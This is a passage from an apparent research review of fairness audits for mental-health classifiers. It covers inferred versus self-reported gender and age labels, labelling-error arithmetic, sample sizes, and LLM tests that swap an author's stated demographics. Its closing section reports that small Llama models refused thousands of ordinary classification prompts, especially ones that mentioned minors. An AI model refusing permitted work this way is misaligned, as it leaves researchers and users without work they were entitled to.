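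Solans Noguero and colleagues write that comparing false negative rates is related to "sufficiency". In the fairness literature, sufficiency means that people with the same prediction are equally likely to have the condition, regardless of group. Equal precision and calibration within groups are examples. Equal false negative rates belong to "separation", which means that the classifier treats people who have the condition alike across groups. The two usually conflict when base rates differ, so a reader who accepts the paper's description would wrongly think it had tested sufficiency.

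"Disparate impact" causes a similar problem. *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* (2025) compares the share of each group that gets a positive prediction, and defines disparate impact as the smaller share divided by the larger. The result can't exceed 1, and by the usual rule of thumb, anything above 0.8 is non-discriminatory. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference* (2025) reports a disparate impact of 2.635 for a model that detects depression from voices. If that is the larger share divided by the smaller, the value under the first paper's definition is 0.38.

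The capped version also depends on which prediction counts as positive. If 20% of women and 10% of men have a condition, a perfect classifier flags exactly those shares. If a flag is the positive prediction, the classifier's disparate impact is 0.10 ÷ 0.20 = 0.5, and it fails the rule. If "healthy" is the positive prediction, the disparate impact is 0.80 ÷ 0.90 = 0.89, and it passes.

### How random labelling errors shrink a gap

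Even with a well-chosen measure, an audit compares users whom an estimator has labelled as women with users whom it has labelled as men. Let *a* be the share of labelled women who are women, and *b* the share of labelled men who are men. These shares are the purities of the two groups. Let the classifier's true positive rates be *t*<sub>w</sub> for women and *t*<sub>m</sub> for men. Suppose also that within each gender it is equally likely to find mislabelled and correctly labelled users. The audit then observes

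rate for labelled women = *a* × *t*<sub>w</sub> + (1 − *a*) × *t*<sub>m</sub>

rate for labelled men = *b* × *t*<sub>m</sub> + (1 − *b*) × *t*<sub>w</sub>

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

observed gap = (*a* + *b* − 1) × (*t*<sub>w</sub> − *t*<sub>m</sub>)

The multiplier is 1 when every label is right and 0 when the labels are pure guesswork.

If 900 of 1,000 users with anorexia are women and an estimator mislabels 12.5% of each gender, it will label about 88 men and 112 women as men. The purity is then 98% for the users labelled as women and 44% for those labelled as men, which gives a multiplier of 0.42. If the classifier finds 80% of the women and 60% of the men, the audited rates will be 79.7% for labelled women and 71.3% for labelled men, a gap of about 8 points instead of 20.

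Researchers who know the purities can recover the true gap by dividing the observed gap by the multiplier, but this also magnifies chance variation, here by a factor of 2.4. The purities also usually differ between cases and controls. If M3 mislabelled 16% of both genders in the Spanish data, the multiplier would be 0.50 for people with anorexia and 0.68 for controls, so the audit would understate a gap in missed cases more than a gap in false alarms.

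If the headline rates of 0.082 and 0.005 are read as rates of missed cases, this correction gives a miss rate of 9% for women and −7% for men. A negative rate is impossible, so something in the assumptions is wrong. M3 may have mislabelled fewer of these users, or its errors may be related to the classifier's. Chance could also explain the negative rate. If 23 of the 50 labelled men were women, the classifier should have missed about two of them, and missing none would not be very surprising.

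With several groups, such as age bands, the rate observed for each labelled group is an average of the true groups' rates, weighted by each true group's share of the labelled group. Mislabelling distorts the results most for small bands. Suppose a diagnostic group has 800 users in their twenties and 50 over 40, and the estimator places 5% of the younger users and 60% of the older ones in the oldest band. That band then contains 40 younger users and 30 older ones, so its results mostly describe people in their twenties.

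### When labelling errors are not random

*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) derives the same kind of mixture for any number of groups and shows what happens when the errors are not random. The researchers linked 1.85 million voters in North Carolina to average monthly car insurance premiums for their area, age and gender. The voters had stated their race, so the researchers could compare results based on stated race with results based on race estimated from names and addresses. The estimates were right for 81% of voters.

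| | Gap in premiums between Black and White voters |
|---|---|
| Stated race | 2.66 |
| Expected from mixing alone | 1.71 |
| Estimated race | 3.42 |

The gap grew, although mixing alone should have shrunk it by about a third. The two-group formula gives a similar figure of 1.59, from purities of 74% and 86%. The estimator is more likely to label people as Black if they live in an area with many Black residents, and premiums also depend on the area, so its errors were related to the outcome. After adjusting for age, gender and the area's income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still larger with estimated race (2.27) than with stated race (1.74). For Asian voters, the same estimator understated the unadjusted gap, giving 1.77 instead of 2.04.

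In mental health audits, writing style can have the same effect as the address. Emotional, self-focused writing may lead the gender estimator to label a user as a woman and the mental health classifier to label the same user as ill. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men have depression, and half of each group write emotionally.

| | Users | Labelled as women | Labelled as men | Share the classifier finds |
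|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, emotional style | 500 | 475 | 25 | 90% |
| Women, plain style | 500 | 375 | 125 | 30% |
| Men, emotional style | 500 | 125 | 375 | 90% |
| Men, plain style | 500 | 25 | 475 | 30% |

The classifier's true positive rate is 60% for both women and men, and the estimator labels gender correctly for 85% of each group. But 600 of the 1,000 people labelled as women write emotionally, compared with 400 of those labelled as men. The audit therefore measures true positive rates of 66% for women and 54% for men, a 12-point gap, even though the true rates are equal.

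The same mechanism can hide a real gap. If the share of women the classifier found were 17 percentage points lower than the share of men in each style, the audit would report equal rates. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) uses counterexamples to prove the general point that predictions can be unrelated to the most likely group label and still depend on the true group.

The eRisk audit inferred both group and illness from the same posts, which could explain some of its gaps. For example, posts about sports betting might make a user look both male and addicted to gambling.

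Age estimates have the same weakness. An older user who writes "I" very often, as people with depression tend to, may be placed in a younger band. The users left in the older bands would then show fewer signs of illness and look harder to detect, even if the classifier worked equally well at every age. Nobody has measured how large these effects are in the eRisk data.

### Ways to test for circular labels

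The three labelling methods in Aguirre and colleagues' audit differ in how well they guard against this circularity. Splitting each user's tweets into two sets prevents a single post from influencing both inferences. A tweet about crying over a boyfriend, for example, can no longer count as evidence both that a user is a woman and that she is depressed. But people tend to write in the same style in both sets. The emotional writers in the example above would still write emotionally in both, so the false gap would remain.

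Labels based on names don't depend on the text, so their errors are less likely to be related to the classifier's. They may still be related, because names are less informative for some ethnic groups, whose members may also write differently.

Keeping only high-confidence labels reduces mislabelling but can make the circularity worse. In an extreme case, the filter would keep only women with an emotional style and men with a plain style. Every label would then be correct, but the measured true positive rates would be 90% for women and 30% for men.

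Known labels solve the problem directly, and even a modest number would help. Researchers could ask a few hundred users for their gender and check whether the classifier finds mislabelled women as often as correctly labelled ones. In the example, it finds 40% of the mislabelled women and 64% of those labelled correctly, so the check would show that the simple correction does not apply.

### Research on missing group labels

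Lenders, insurers and employers also often lack the group labels they need for an audit, and most research on the problem comes from those fields. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) summarises some of the theory, including a result that the error in a measured gap is proportional to both the estimator's error rate and the true gap. This result must depend on an assumption like the one behind the purity formula, because in the example with the two writing styles the true gap is zero but the error is 12 points. Bharti, Yi and Sulam instead derive upper limits on the true equalized odds gap. An auditor can calculate these limits from the estimator's error and the rates observed for the estimated groups.

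Limits of this kind can be wide. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) considers the case where group labels and outcomes are in separate datasets, and works out every combination that would fit both. Suppose an auditor knows only that a system found 107 of 134 users with anorexia, and that 102 of the 134 were women and 32 were men. The system must have found at least 5 of the men and could have found all 32, so its true positive rate for men is between 16% and 100%. For women, the range is 74% to 100%. The auditor can narrow these ranges only with more information about which users are men.

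Another option is to keep the estimator's probabilities instead of turning them into labels. A user with a 60% probability of being a woman then counts partly towards each group. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) tests a method of this type on income differences between racial groups in US census data, where the true labels were available. For the contrast that the estimator captured best, the method gave a difference of 0.034 (standard error 0.017), compared with 0.028 from the true labels. For two other contrasts, on which the estimator provided little information, the method's estimates were far from those based on the true labels.

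*Impact on bias mitigation algorithms* cites a study in which several models inferred a sensitive attribute with similar accuracy (82% to 85%) but made different mistakes, which affected how well they could measure fairness. In the paper's own experiments on correcting unfairness, the researchers flipped race or gender labels in two datasets to create eleven levels of accuracy from 0% to 100%, applied six correction methods using the altered labels, and judged the results with the true ones. They also ran three existing gender estimators on the tweets of 736 politicians.

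When group labels were reasonably accurate, the corrected classifiers were fairer than uncorrected ones, and the disparate impact remover was the least sensitive to errors in them. However, the simulations flipped labels at random. They allowed for different error rates in the two groups, but not for errors related to a person's writing. The researchers also judged fairness by disparate impact, so the results do not show whether the corrections would equalise the rate of missed diagnoses across groups.

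*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) proposes nine items that every such audit should disclose. Its experiments on four prediction tasks with US census survey data show that the way group labels go missing can change both the measured gaps between groups and the correction an audit recommends.

### Uncertainty in small groups

Even with perfect labels, a few dozen cases give only a rough estimate of a group's true positive rate. If a system finds 26 of the 32 men with anorexia and 82 of the 102 women, its true positive rate is about 80% for both. But the 95% confidence intervals run from 65% to 91% for men and from 72% to 87% for women, so the true rate could be considerably higher for either group. Even a classifier that misses none of 50 men with a condition could have a true miss rate of about 6%.

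An audit needs about 290 users with the condition in each group to have a four in five chance of finding a statistically significant difference between true positive rates of 80% and 70%. If mislabelling shrinks that 10-point gap to 4 points, as it would in the example with 900 women and 100 men, the audit needs about 1,500 in each group. The largest diagnostic group in the eRisk collections, for gambling, has 348 users of both genders combined.

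Researchers can easily underestimate this uncertainty if they train a classifier many times and treat the runs as new people. Junias and colleagues report that one model identified 82% of the women with depression and 73% of the men, with a *t* statistic of 95 and a p-value below 0.001. The test compared ten runs on a dataset with 23 depressed women and 19 depressed men. Among 19 men, that gap amounts to fewer than two people. Treating the people as the sample gives a 95% interval for the gap from about 17 points in the men's favour to 34 points in the women's. The small p-value shows only that retraining on these participants gives much the same result each time. The margins in Aguirre and colleagues' audit have a similar limitation.

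Researchers would get a better interval by also resampling the test users. If gender is estimated, they can redraw each user's gender in every round from the estimator's probabilities, so that the interval also reflects uncertainty about the labels. This still assumes that the probabilities are accurate and that the estimator's errors are unrelated to the classifier's.

Auditors also need to decide how large a gap matters. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), a company's audit of software that helps decide whether an insurer will approve a treatment, uses a tolerance of 5 percentage points in either direction. The estimated gaps by sex and age were within this tolerance, while the intervals for race and ethnicity were wider and the evidence weaker. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) distinguishes between using a tolerance to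 certify a violation and using it to screen for problems. Certification requires strong evidence that the gap exceeds the tolerance, while screening allows more false alarms to miss fewer real problems.

With 32 men, an audit of anorexia classifiers can do little more than screen for gaps, and finding no significant gap would not show that a classifier is fair. If the true positive rate is about 80%, researchers would need roughly 490 women and 490 men with the condition to conclude with 95% confidence that the gap is smaller than 5 points, even if the observed gap were zero.

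## Studies in which users' age and gender were known

Researchers don't need to estimate users' gender and age if users state them or give them in a survey. This avoids mislabelling users, which can shrink or inflate the gap between groups measured in an audit, and it avoids guessing the labels from the same posts the classifier uses. But only some people disclose these details or agree to share their posts, and they may write differently from everyone else.

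### Reddit users who displayed their gender

Sherman and colleagues collected posts from 2019 in r/AskMen and r/AskWomen, subreddits where people ask questions of men and women respectively. Many users there display a flair such as "Male", "Dude" or "♀". From these flairs, the researchers identified 15,140 men and 11,241 women, and they excluded 59 users whose flairs were inconsistent. They then downloaded everything the men and women had written on Reddit that year, about 20 million posts and comments. They classified anyone who had written in r/depression as depressed.

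By this definition, 6.3% of the women and 4.8% of the men had depression, so women were about 1.3 times as likely to have it. In the eRisk depression collection, where genders were estimated, women were about nine times as likely to have it. The two collections define depression differently, but the ratio based on known genders is far closer to what surveys find. This is another reason to doubt the estimated genders in eRisk.

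Sherman and colleagues trained one model on men and another on women, with words, short phrases and LIWC categories as features. They left out users with fewer than five posts, removed everything written in r/depression, and filtered out terms that people use to disclose a diagnosis. Because depressed users were rare, the researchers sampled a similar number of controls.

Both models did better on men. One scored 0.770 on men and 0.702 on women, and the other scored 0.758 and 0.707. The article's text does not name the measure, which is most likely accuracy or AUC. With either measure, the larger gap of 0.068 has a 95% interval from about zero to 0.14 or 0.15, because the test sets held only about 308 men and 265 women. The smaller gap does not independently confirm the larger one, because the researchers tested both models on the same people. A gender gap is therefore plausible but not firmly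 established. Base rates cannot explain it, even if the measure was F1, because about 46% of the users of each gender had the depression label.

Sherman and colleagues concluded from the distribution of the predictions that the models flagged too many women as depressed. Similarly, most false alarms in the audit of Spanish tweets about anorexia appear, from the figures, to have concerned women.

### Words that point in opposite directions

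The researchers also compared the weights that the two models had given to the 50,967 features they shared. Many features worked the same way for both genders. "Feel", "sleep", "alone" and "I" pointed towards depression, and "wedding", "church" and "fun" pointed away from it. Others differed:

| Word or phrase | Among men | Among women |
|---|---|---|
| "my mum" | Depression | Control |
| "my son" | Control | Depression |
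| "gay" | Control | Depression |
| "my husband" | Control | Roughly neutral |
| "trump" | Roughly neutral | Depression |
| Words about money | Control | Depression (slightly) |

Sherman and colleagues speculate that people get on better with relatives of their own gender, that men who talk openly about being gay are in relatively good mental health, and that money worries women more because they earn less. "My son" also indicates that the writer is a parent and probably not a teenager. The researchers did not know anyone's age, so such words could reflect age differences as well as gender differences.

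A classifier for both genders usually has to give each word or phrase a single weight. Suppose the right weight for "my mum" is +1 for men and −1 for women. A classifier trained on equal numbers of men and women would give it a weight near zero and lose the information. One trained on a sample that is 80% men would give it a weight near +0.6 and overestimate depression in women who mention their mothers.

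Sherman and colleagues' own scores are evidence against their view that a few words with gender-specific meanings caused the gap between men and women. If such meanings mattered much, predictions for each gender should be clearly better with the model trained on that gender, but switching models changed the score by only 0.012 for men and 0.005 for women.

### Why Sherman and colleagues do not claim a causal effect

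The researchers wanted to know whether gender is a confounder, meaning that it affects both how people post and whether a model predicts depression. Showing this would require changing a person's gender while holding everything else fixed. They propose approximating this by training a model to recognise gender, working out the typical features of a male and a female user, substituting these for a real user's features, and seeing how the depression prediction changes. They concede that this would not prove causation either. It also could not show how gender affects the words people use, because the procedure replaces those words.

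Other explanations remain open. People can display a false gender, and those who display one may differ from those who do not. The depression label is a larger worry, since some people write in r/depression to get advice about a friend or relative. Suppose a quarter of the women labelled as depressed were there for someone else and wrote like controls, while all the labelled men were depressed. If the models had an AUC of 0.77 for both genders, the measured AUC for women would be

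0.75 × 0.77 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.70

That would account for the whole gap. Nobody knows how many such users there were.

### Facebook posts linked to medical records

Hospital records include gender and age along with the diagnosis. In the emergency department study by Eichstaedt and colleagues, age, gender and race together predicted a later depression diagnosis with an AUC of 0.57. Facebook language predicted it with an AUC of 0.69, and adding demographics did not improve the prediction.

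Most of the AUC of 0.57 must come from gender. Women made up 86.8% of the patients with depression and 74.7% of the others, so gender alone gives an AUC of about 0.56. The two groups differed in average age by only about a year.

The study shows that language contains information about depression beyond age and gender, but not whether the classifier works equally well for women and men. Only about 15 of the 114 patients with depression were men. Eichstaedt and colleagues looked for language associated with depression in each gender separately, but had too few men to find any among them. If a classifier correctly identified 12 of 15 men with depression, the 95% interval for its true positive rate among men would run from 55% to 93%.

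*Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts* (Merchant, Asch and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to 21 categories of illness among 999 patients. It used the same recruitment effort and 949,530 Facebook updates, so its results are not an independent replication. For each category, it compared models based on demographics, on language, and on both. Adding language to demographics improved prediction for 18 categories, and depression, anxiety and psychoses were among those that gained the most. With language, the AUC was 0.64 for depression, 0.66 for anxiety and 0.58 for psychoses.

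Merchant and colleagues studied a sample of patients that was 76% female and 71% Black, with 70% aged 30 or younger. They do not report accuracy separately by gender or age group, but they warn that the links between language and illness may vary across populations, and that researchers may have to look for new markers in each.

### Tweets linked to symptom questionnaires

In *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions*, Kelley, Ní Mhaonaigh and colleagues (2022) found that age and gender predicted depression better than language did. They recruited adults, mostly through a site for paid online tasks, who shared their tweets and filled in questionnaires on depression and eight other aspects of mental health. The 1,006 people they analysed were 30.5 years old on average, and 66% were women. Younger participants and women reported more symptoms of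 depression.

Kelley and colleagues trained a regression on LIWC features from 70% of the participants and used it to predict the depression scores of the other 30%. To measure what age and gender contribute alone, they shuffled the text features between people, so that the model kept the same number of inputs but the language no longer matched the person. The results below are shares of the variation in depression scores that each model explained:

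- language alone: 2.5%
- age and gender, with shuffled language: 3.9%
- age, gender and language: 4.5%

Language therefore added only 0.6 percentage points to the 3.9% that age and gender already explained. Roughly three quarters of the 2.5% that language explained on its own overlapped with age and gender, as one would expect if the model had partly learned to recognise young women. The test included about 300 people, so these shares are imprecise and the 0.6-point gain could be due to chance.

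The features may also have been too crude. In *Head versus heart*, BERT embeddings predicted depression scores better than age and gender did. The table compares the studies.

| | Measure | Demographics alone | Language alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eichstaedt and colleagues | AUC | 0.57 | 0.69 | No improvement |
| Kelley and colleagues | Correlation | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| *Head versus heart* | Correlation | 0.253 | 0.312 | 0.321 |

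Kelley and colleagues checked whether their model's errors depended on how much people tweeted or how many followers they had, and found no relation. They did not report the same check for gender or age, although they knew both for every participant.

They also showed how much the source of the depression label affects a classifier's performance. When they counted people as depressed if their tweets contained a word beginning with "depress", a classifier reached an AUC of 0.83, even after they removed data from the days on which people had used such words. When they used questionnaire scores as the label for the same people, the AUC was about 0.57. Only half of those who had used the words met the questionnaire's cut-off for depression. Sherman and colleagues also based their label on what users posted, so their scores may likewise measure how well a model recognises people who talk about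 depression.

### Who agrees to share their posts

Consent can change the make-up of a sample in ways that differ by age. *Active night-time tweeting is associated with meaningfully lower mental wellbeing* (2025) compares the 623 members of a British birth cohort who provided Twitter data with the 33,419 people in the wider cohort. In the younger generation, aged 27 or 28 on average in 2020, women were 49% of the cohort but 66% of those who provided data. In their parents' generation, the figures were 80% and 58%. Some of these differences must reflect who uses Twitter rather than who consents.

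A lopsided sample does not by itself distort a comparison of error rates, since an audit calculates them separately for women and men. The comparison goes wrong if the people who take part are easier or harder to classify than those who don't, and if this differs by gender. Suppose half of all men with depression write openly about their feelings and a classifier finds 80% of them, while the other half are guarded and it finds 40%. Its true positive rate for men is 60%. If the open men are three times as likely to share their posts, the audit will measure

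0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%

If women with depression have the same mix of styles but share their posts equally often in both, the audit will measure 60% for them. It will then show a 10-point gap favouring men that does not exist among people in general, even though every gender label is correct.

Researchers can rarely check for this, because they have no posts from the people who declined. Eichstaedt and colleagues approached 11,224 patients, of whom 2,903 agreed to share their posts and records and 1,175 were able to log in to Facebook.

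### Older adults

The estimator used in the eRisk audit found few users over 40, a problem that studies can solve by recruiting older people directly. For *Naturalistic Online Language as a Marker of Depression*, Rutter, Edinger and colleagues (2026) recruited people aged 50 and over through a paid survey site and asked for their account names, age, sex and history of depression. They analysed 688 Reddit users and 210 users of Bluesky, a site similar to Twitter. Nearly three quarters of each group had been diagnosed with depression at some point.

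The researchers used a standard word-based tool to score how positive or negative each person's posts were. On Bluesky, people with a past diagnosis wrote somewhat more negatively (a correlation of −0.16). The paper gives a p-value below 0.001, but a correlation of that size among 210 people would normally give about 0.02. On Reddit, people with more severe current symptoms also wrote slightly more negatively (−0.09), but this was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

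They also counted phrases typical of distorted thinking, such as "nobody" or "everyone will believe". In the team's earlier Twitter research, depressed users of all ages had used such phrases more often than others. The older Reddit users showed no such difference. On Bluesky, those with a diagnosis used the phrases less often, but this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for age and sex. A classifier that relied on such phrases might therefore do poorly on older users of these sites. But Rutter and colleagues did not build a classifier, and they included no younger people for comparison, so the platform rather than age could explain why the results differed from those on Twitter. They acknowledge that they reached only people willing to disclose their diagnosis and share their posts.

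In *Cross-Demographic Portability of Deep NLP-Based Depression Models*, Rutowski, Shriberg and colleagues (2024) directly compared age groups using transcribed speech. They trained a language model on the answers that people aged 18 to 65, 30 on average, gave to an app's questions about subjects such as their home life, with labels from a depression questionnaire. They then tested the model on new speakers of similar ages and on patients of a retirement community.

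| Age | AUC, general group | AUC, retirement community |
|---|---|---|
| 18–25 | 0.829 | – |
| 26–35 | 0.825 | – |
| 36–45 | 0.820 | – |
| 46–65 | 0.813 | 0.782 |
| Over 65 | 0.733 | 0.688 |

(The table omits the retirement community's under-46s, who supplied only 70 recordings.)

Performance barely changed up to age 65 and then dropped. The general group included only 23 recordings of people over 65. The retirement community supplied 328, but many people there recorded several sessions, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Rutowski and colleagues suggest that the transcription software may have worked less well for older speakers, a problem that does not affect written posts.

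### Adolescents

Tools designed for adults can misclassify adolescents' language. For *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026) collected what young people typed on their phones, including private messages and searches. They built a word list that includes youth slang such as "kms" ("kill myself"), and it outperformed two existing lists. Staff read all 8,247 entries that the list flagged in one group of adolescents and judged 53% to be about suicide. Of those, about 20% were jokes or exaggeration, and only about 15% sincerely expressed the writer's own current, active suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

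Bloom and colleagues' list for detecting suicide-related entries had an F1 of 0.68 among high-risk adolescents aged 13 to 18 and 0.40 in a less severely affected group aged 8 to 16. Such entries were about seven times rarer in the younger group, which lowers F1 even if error rates stay the same. In the older group, the list found 86% of suicide-related entries and wrongly flagged about 0.3% of the others. At these error rates, F1 in the younger group would have been 0.27, so the observed 0.40 does not suggest that the list worked less well there. The result is based on 34 suicide-related entries from 30 participants. The list also detected what a message was about, which is easier than inferring a condition from someone's posts.

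### The gender gap with known and inferred labels

The table compares the direction of the gender gap across the main tests.

| | Gender label | Task | Better results for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherman and colleagues | Known | Depression, Reddit | Men |
| Gierschmann | Known | Symptoms of depression in sentences, Reddit | Mostly men |
| Rutowski and colleagues | Known | Depression, speech | Neither, or women among older patients |
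| Aguirre and colleagues | Inferred | Depression, Twitter | Neither among White users; mixed among people of colour |
| Solans Noguero and colleagues | Inferred | Anorexia, Twitter | Men |
| Aragón and colleagues | Inferred | Anorexia and self-harm, Reddit | Women |
| Aragón and colleagues | Inferred | Gambling, Reddit | Men |

In both tests on Reddit users of known gender, the models did better on men, but Gierschmann's main test used sentences from only eight people. The speech study is much larger, with recordings from 1,799 women and 1,238 men in its general group. The AUC in that group was 0.827 for women and 0.825 for men, and a gap of more than about 0.045 in either direction is unlikely. Women are therefore not always harder to classify. Among the older patients, the AUC was 0.784 for women and 0.752 for men, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

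The studies differ too much for anyone to attribute their results to the gender labels. Sherman and colleagues used Reddit, separate models for each gender, controls not matched by age, and a label based on posting in a forum. Aguirre and colleagues used Twitter, one model for everyone, age-matched controls, and self-reported diagnoses. The eRisk audit also used Reddit, but it had no results for depression, so it shares no mental health condition with the study by Sherman and colleagues.

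A cleaner test would keep the users and the classifier the same and change only the gender labels. Sherman and colleagues share their data with researchers who sign an agreement, so one could run a gender estimator on those users, repeat the audit with the inferred labels, and measure how much the gap changes. One could also add the thousands of controls that Sherman and colleagues left out to balance the groups, because the original test had only about 142 women without the depression label, too few to measure precisely how often the models wrongly flag women.

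## Experiments with large language models

Sherman and colleagues had to train their classifiers on thousands of labelled users. A large language model can classify a post without such training, and researchers can also tell it the author's gender or age. They can therefore test fairness in two ways. The first is to compare the model's accuracy on posts by real women and men, or younger and older users, as the audits of trained classifiers did. The second is to keep a post fixed and change only the stated gender or age of its author.

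The second design is popular partly because it needs no information about the real authors. *Mental-LLM* (2023) tested language models mainly on Reddit posts and could not compare groups because its datasets were anonymous.

### Changing only the stated gender or age

An invented post reads, "I'm 28F and moved here for work in March. I sleep about four hours a night and keep cancelling on people." A researcher asks a model whether the post's author is likely to have depression, then changes "28F" to "28M" and asks again. If the answer changes from yes to no, the stated gender caused the change, because nothing else in the post is different. Changing the tag to "58F" tests age in the same way.

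This reasoning assumes that a model answers the same question the same way each time, but many models do not. Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, asked four models to fill in a depression questionnaire as a person of a given description might. With default settings, a third of these simulated people moved to a different severity category when Keough repeated the same prompt. Turning off randomness in the output greatly reduced these changes for GPT-4o-mini but made no clear difference for GLM-4.7. Researchers therefore need to run each version of a post more than once and check that the effect of gender exceeds the variation between runs.

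Posts often contain other clues to the author's gender or age. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical advice, also swapped pronouns and words such as "wife" and "husband". Changing only the tag on a woman's post that mentioned "my husband" would have made the author a man married to a man. Age is harder to swap, since a post about final exams sounds odd from a 58-year-old.

The design avoids some problems of ordinary audits. It needs no demographic estimator, and every post appears once in each group, so the base rates are identical and cannot distort F1.

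A test that changes only the gender tag misses differences in how groups write. Suppose men with depression write more guardedly than women with depression, and a model that ignores the tag identifies 80% of the women and 60% of the men. Changing the tag never changes the model's answers, so the test shows no gap. The test also assumes that the same words mean the same thing whoever writes them, but Sherman and colleagues found that "my mum" indicated depression in men's posts and its absence in women's.

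A changed answer can also be correct. Suppose 20% of women and 10% of men have depression, and people with depression are three times as likely as others to write a certain post. The probability that its author has depression is then 43% for a woman (odds of 0.25 × 3 = 0.75) and 25% for a man (odds of 0.11 × 3 = 0.33). A calibrated system that flags anyone above 40% would flag only the woman. The fixed-post test would count this as bias, although the system is using a real difference in base rates.

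Language models seem to have learned such differences. In Keough's experiment, models that were given no post to read assigned men an average of 6.6 points out of 24 and women 7.4, compared with 2.5 and 3.4 in US survey data. The models overestimated symptoms for both genders but got the difference between them about right. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025), the open model OLMo-7B-Instruct read hospital summaries that stated the patient's gender and rated women's risk of depression 3.6% higher than men's.

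### Sixty versions of each post

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test of this kind in *Unveiling and Mitigating Bias in Mental Health Analysis with Large Language Models*. Six of their eight datasets came from Reddit, and the other two contained emails from cancer patients and short text messages. The tasks included detecting stress, rating suicide risk and identifying the cause of someone's distress.

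Researchers wrote 60 descriptions of a post's author and added each in turn to every test post. Two gave only a gender and four gave only an age group (child, young adult, middle-aged adult or older adult). The rest covered race, religion, nationality, sexuality and combinations such as "Black female youth". The researchers tested ten language models, from TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, to GPT-4, along with four smaller models of the BERT family that they trained on each task. To limit costs, they used 200 posts from most datasets.

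GPT-4 was the most accurate language model on six of the eight datasets when the prompt contained no worked examples, but it did not always beat the trained models. On stress, MentalRoBERTa, a BERT-type model developed for mental health text, had an F1 of 0.775 and an unfairness score of 8.0%, compared with 0.734 and 38.8% for GPT-4.

Wang and colleagues call this score equalized odds, which is supposed to measure how much true and false positive rates vary between groups, with 0% as the ideal. The paper does not give the exact formula, and some values are hard to interpret as gaps. Gemma-2B and Phi-3-mini both scored exactly 50.0% on stress, with an F1 of about 0.69. If half the posts are labelled as stressed, a model that flags every post has an F1 of 0.67. Such a model treats all groups identically, so its unfairness score should be 0%. But the average of its false negative rate (0%) and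 false positive rate (100%) would be 50%, so the score may partly measure ordinary errors.

This also makes it hard to judge the finding that larger language models were generally fairer. The larger models were more accurate too, and a fairness score that partly counts errors would improve for that reason alone.

The scores for gender and age were better than those for religion and nationality. Wang and colleagues write that models found mental health problems more often when a post supposedly came from a woman or a young person, but they illustrate this with single examples and give no rates. Some of their prompts may have encouraged this pattern, because the worked examples they gave some models used the description of the post's author as evidence, as in the explanation that family dynamics can be a significant source of stress for a middle-aged adult.

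### Prompts that ask for fairness

Wang and colleagues then tried four instructions meant to reduce bias on three datasets with poor fairness scores. The datasets covered stress, interpersonal risk (feeling isolated or a burden to others) and aspects of wellness. The table shows the results for GPT-4 when prompted without worked examples.

| Instruction | Stress, F1 | Stress, unfairness | Risk, F1 | Risk, unfairness | Wellness, F1 | Wellness, unfairness |
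|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.734 | 38.8% | 0.578 | 37.5% | 0.798 | 25.2% |
| Disregard the author's demographics | 0.798 | 35.4% | 0.653 | 30.3% | 0.815 | 23.3% |
| Consider how the answer would change for another group | 0.794 | 33.8% | 0.639 | 30.8% | 0.796 | 24.8% |
| Answer as a doctor from a given group | 0.804 | 36.2% | 0.646 | 29.5% | 0.807 | 23.9% |
| Check the answer for bias and adjust it | 0.787 | 31.6% | 0.642 | 28.2% | 0.802 | 20.6% |

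Asking GPT-4, Gemma-2B and Llama 3 to check their answers for bias gave each model its lowest unfairness score on all three datasets. Most of the unfairness remained, though, and GPT-4's score for stress was still 31.6%.

It is also unclear whether mentioning bias caused the improvement. On stress and interpersonal risk, all four instructions raised GPT-4's F1 by at least five points, even the instruction to answer as a doctor from a given group. Perhaps any instruction to think more carefully about the case would have helped. A control prompt that asked the model to reconsider its answer, without mentioning bias or demographics, could have tested this. The scores are also averages over all 60 descriptions, so they do not show how much the instructions reduced the effect of gender or age.

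Other studies report larger effects from such prompts, but they measured bias in the text that models generate. In *Mental Health Equity in LLMs* (2025), two prompting techniques reduced measured bias in answers about mental health by 66% to 94%. *Can AI Relate* (2024) reports that mentioning demographics in the prompt can reduce bias in GPT-4's replies to people seeking support. Neither result shows that the models would detect a condition equally well in women and men.

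### The same test on models from 2025

In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) repeated the fixed-post test with newer models on two of the same datasets. Models identify the cause of distress in Reddit posts in one dataset, and the source of stress, such as school, money or family, in short text messages in the other. The table shows how many points F1 (on a scale of 0 to 100) changed in the text-message task when the prompt stated one attribute of the author.

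| Model | F1 with no attribute | Male | Female | Minor | Adult | Senior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.3 | −0.7 | −1.2 | −2.1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.6 | −0.4 | −0.7 | −1.4 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| o4-mini | 63.1 | −0.7 | −1.0 | −1.7 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.9 | −1.3 | −1.5 | −2.9 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.5 | −9.6 | −10.6 | −35.5 | −1.9 | −1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.8 | −14.0 | −13.9 | −34.7 | −6.5 | −6.0 |

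Gender had almost no effect on the larger models' performance. All the models in the table did worst when the prompt described the author as a minor, and the two Llama models' F1 scores fell by more than half. Mekky and colleagues attribute this mainly to refusals. The 3B model declined to answer over 6,200 prompts and the 8B model over 9,900, especially when the prompt mentioned a minor or a teenager.

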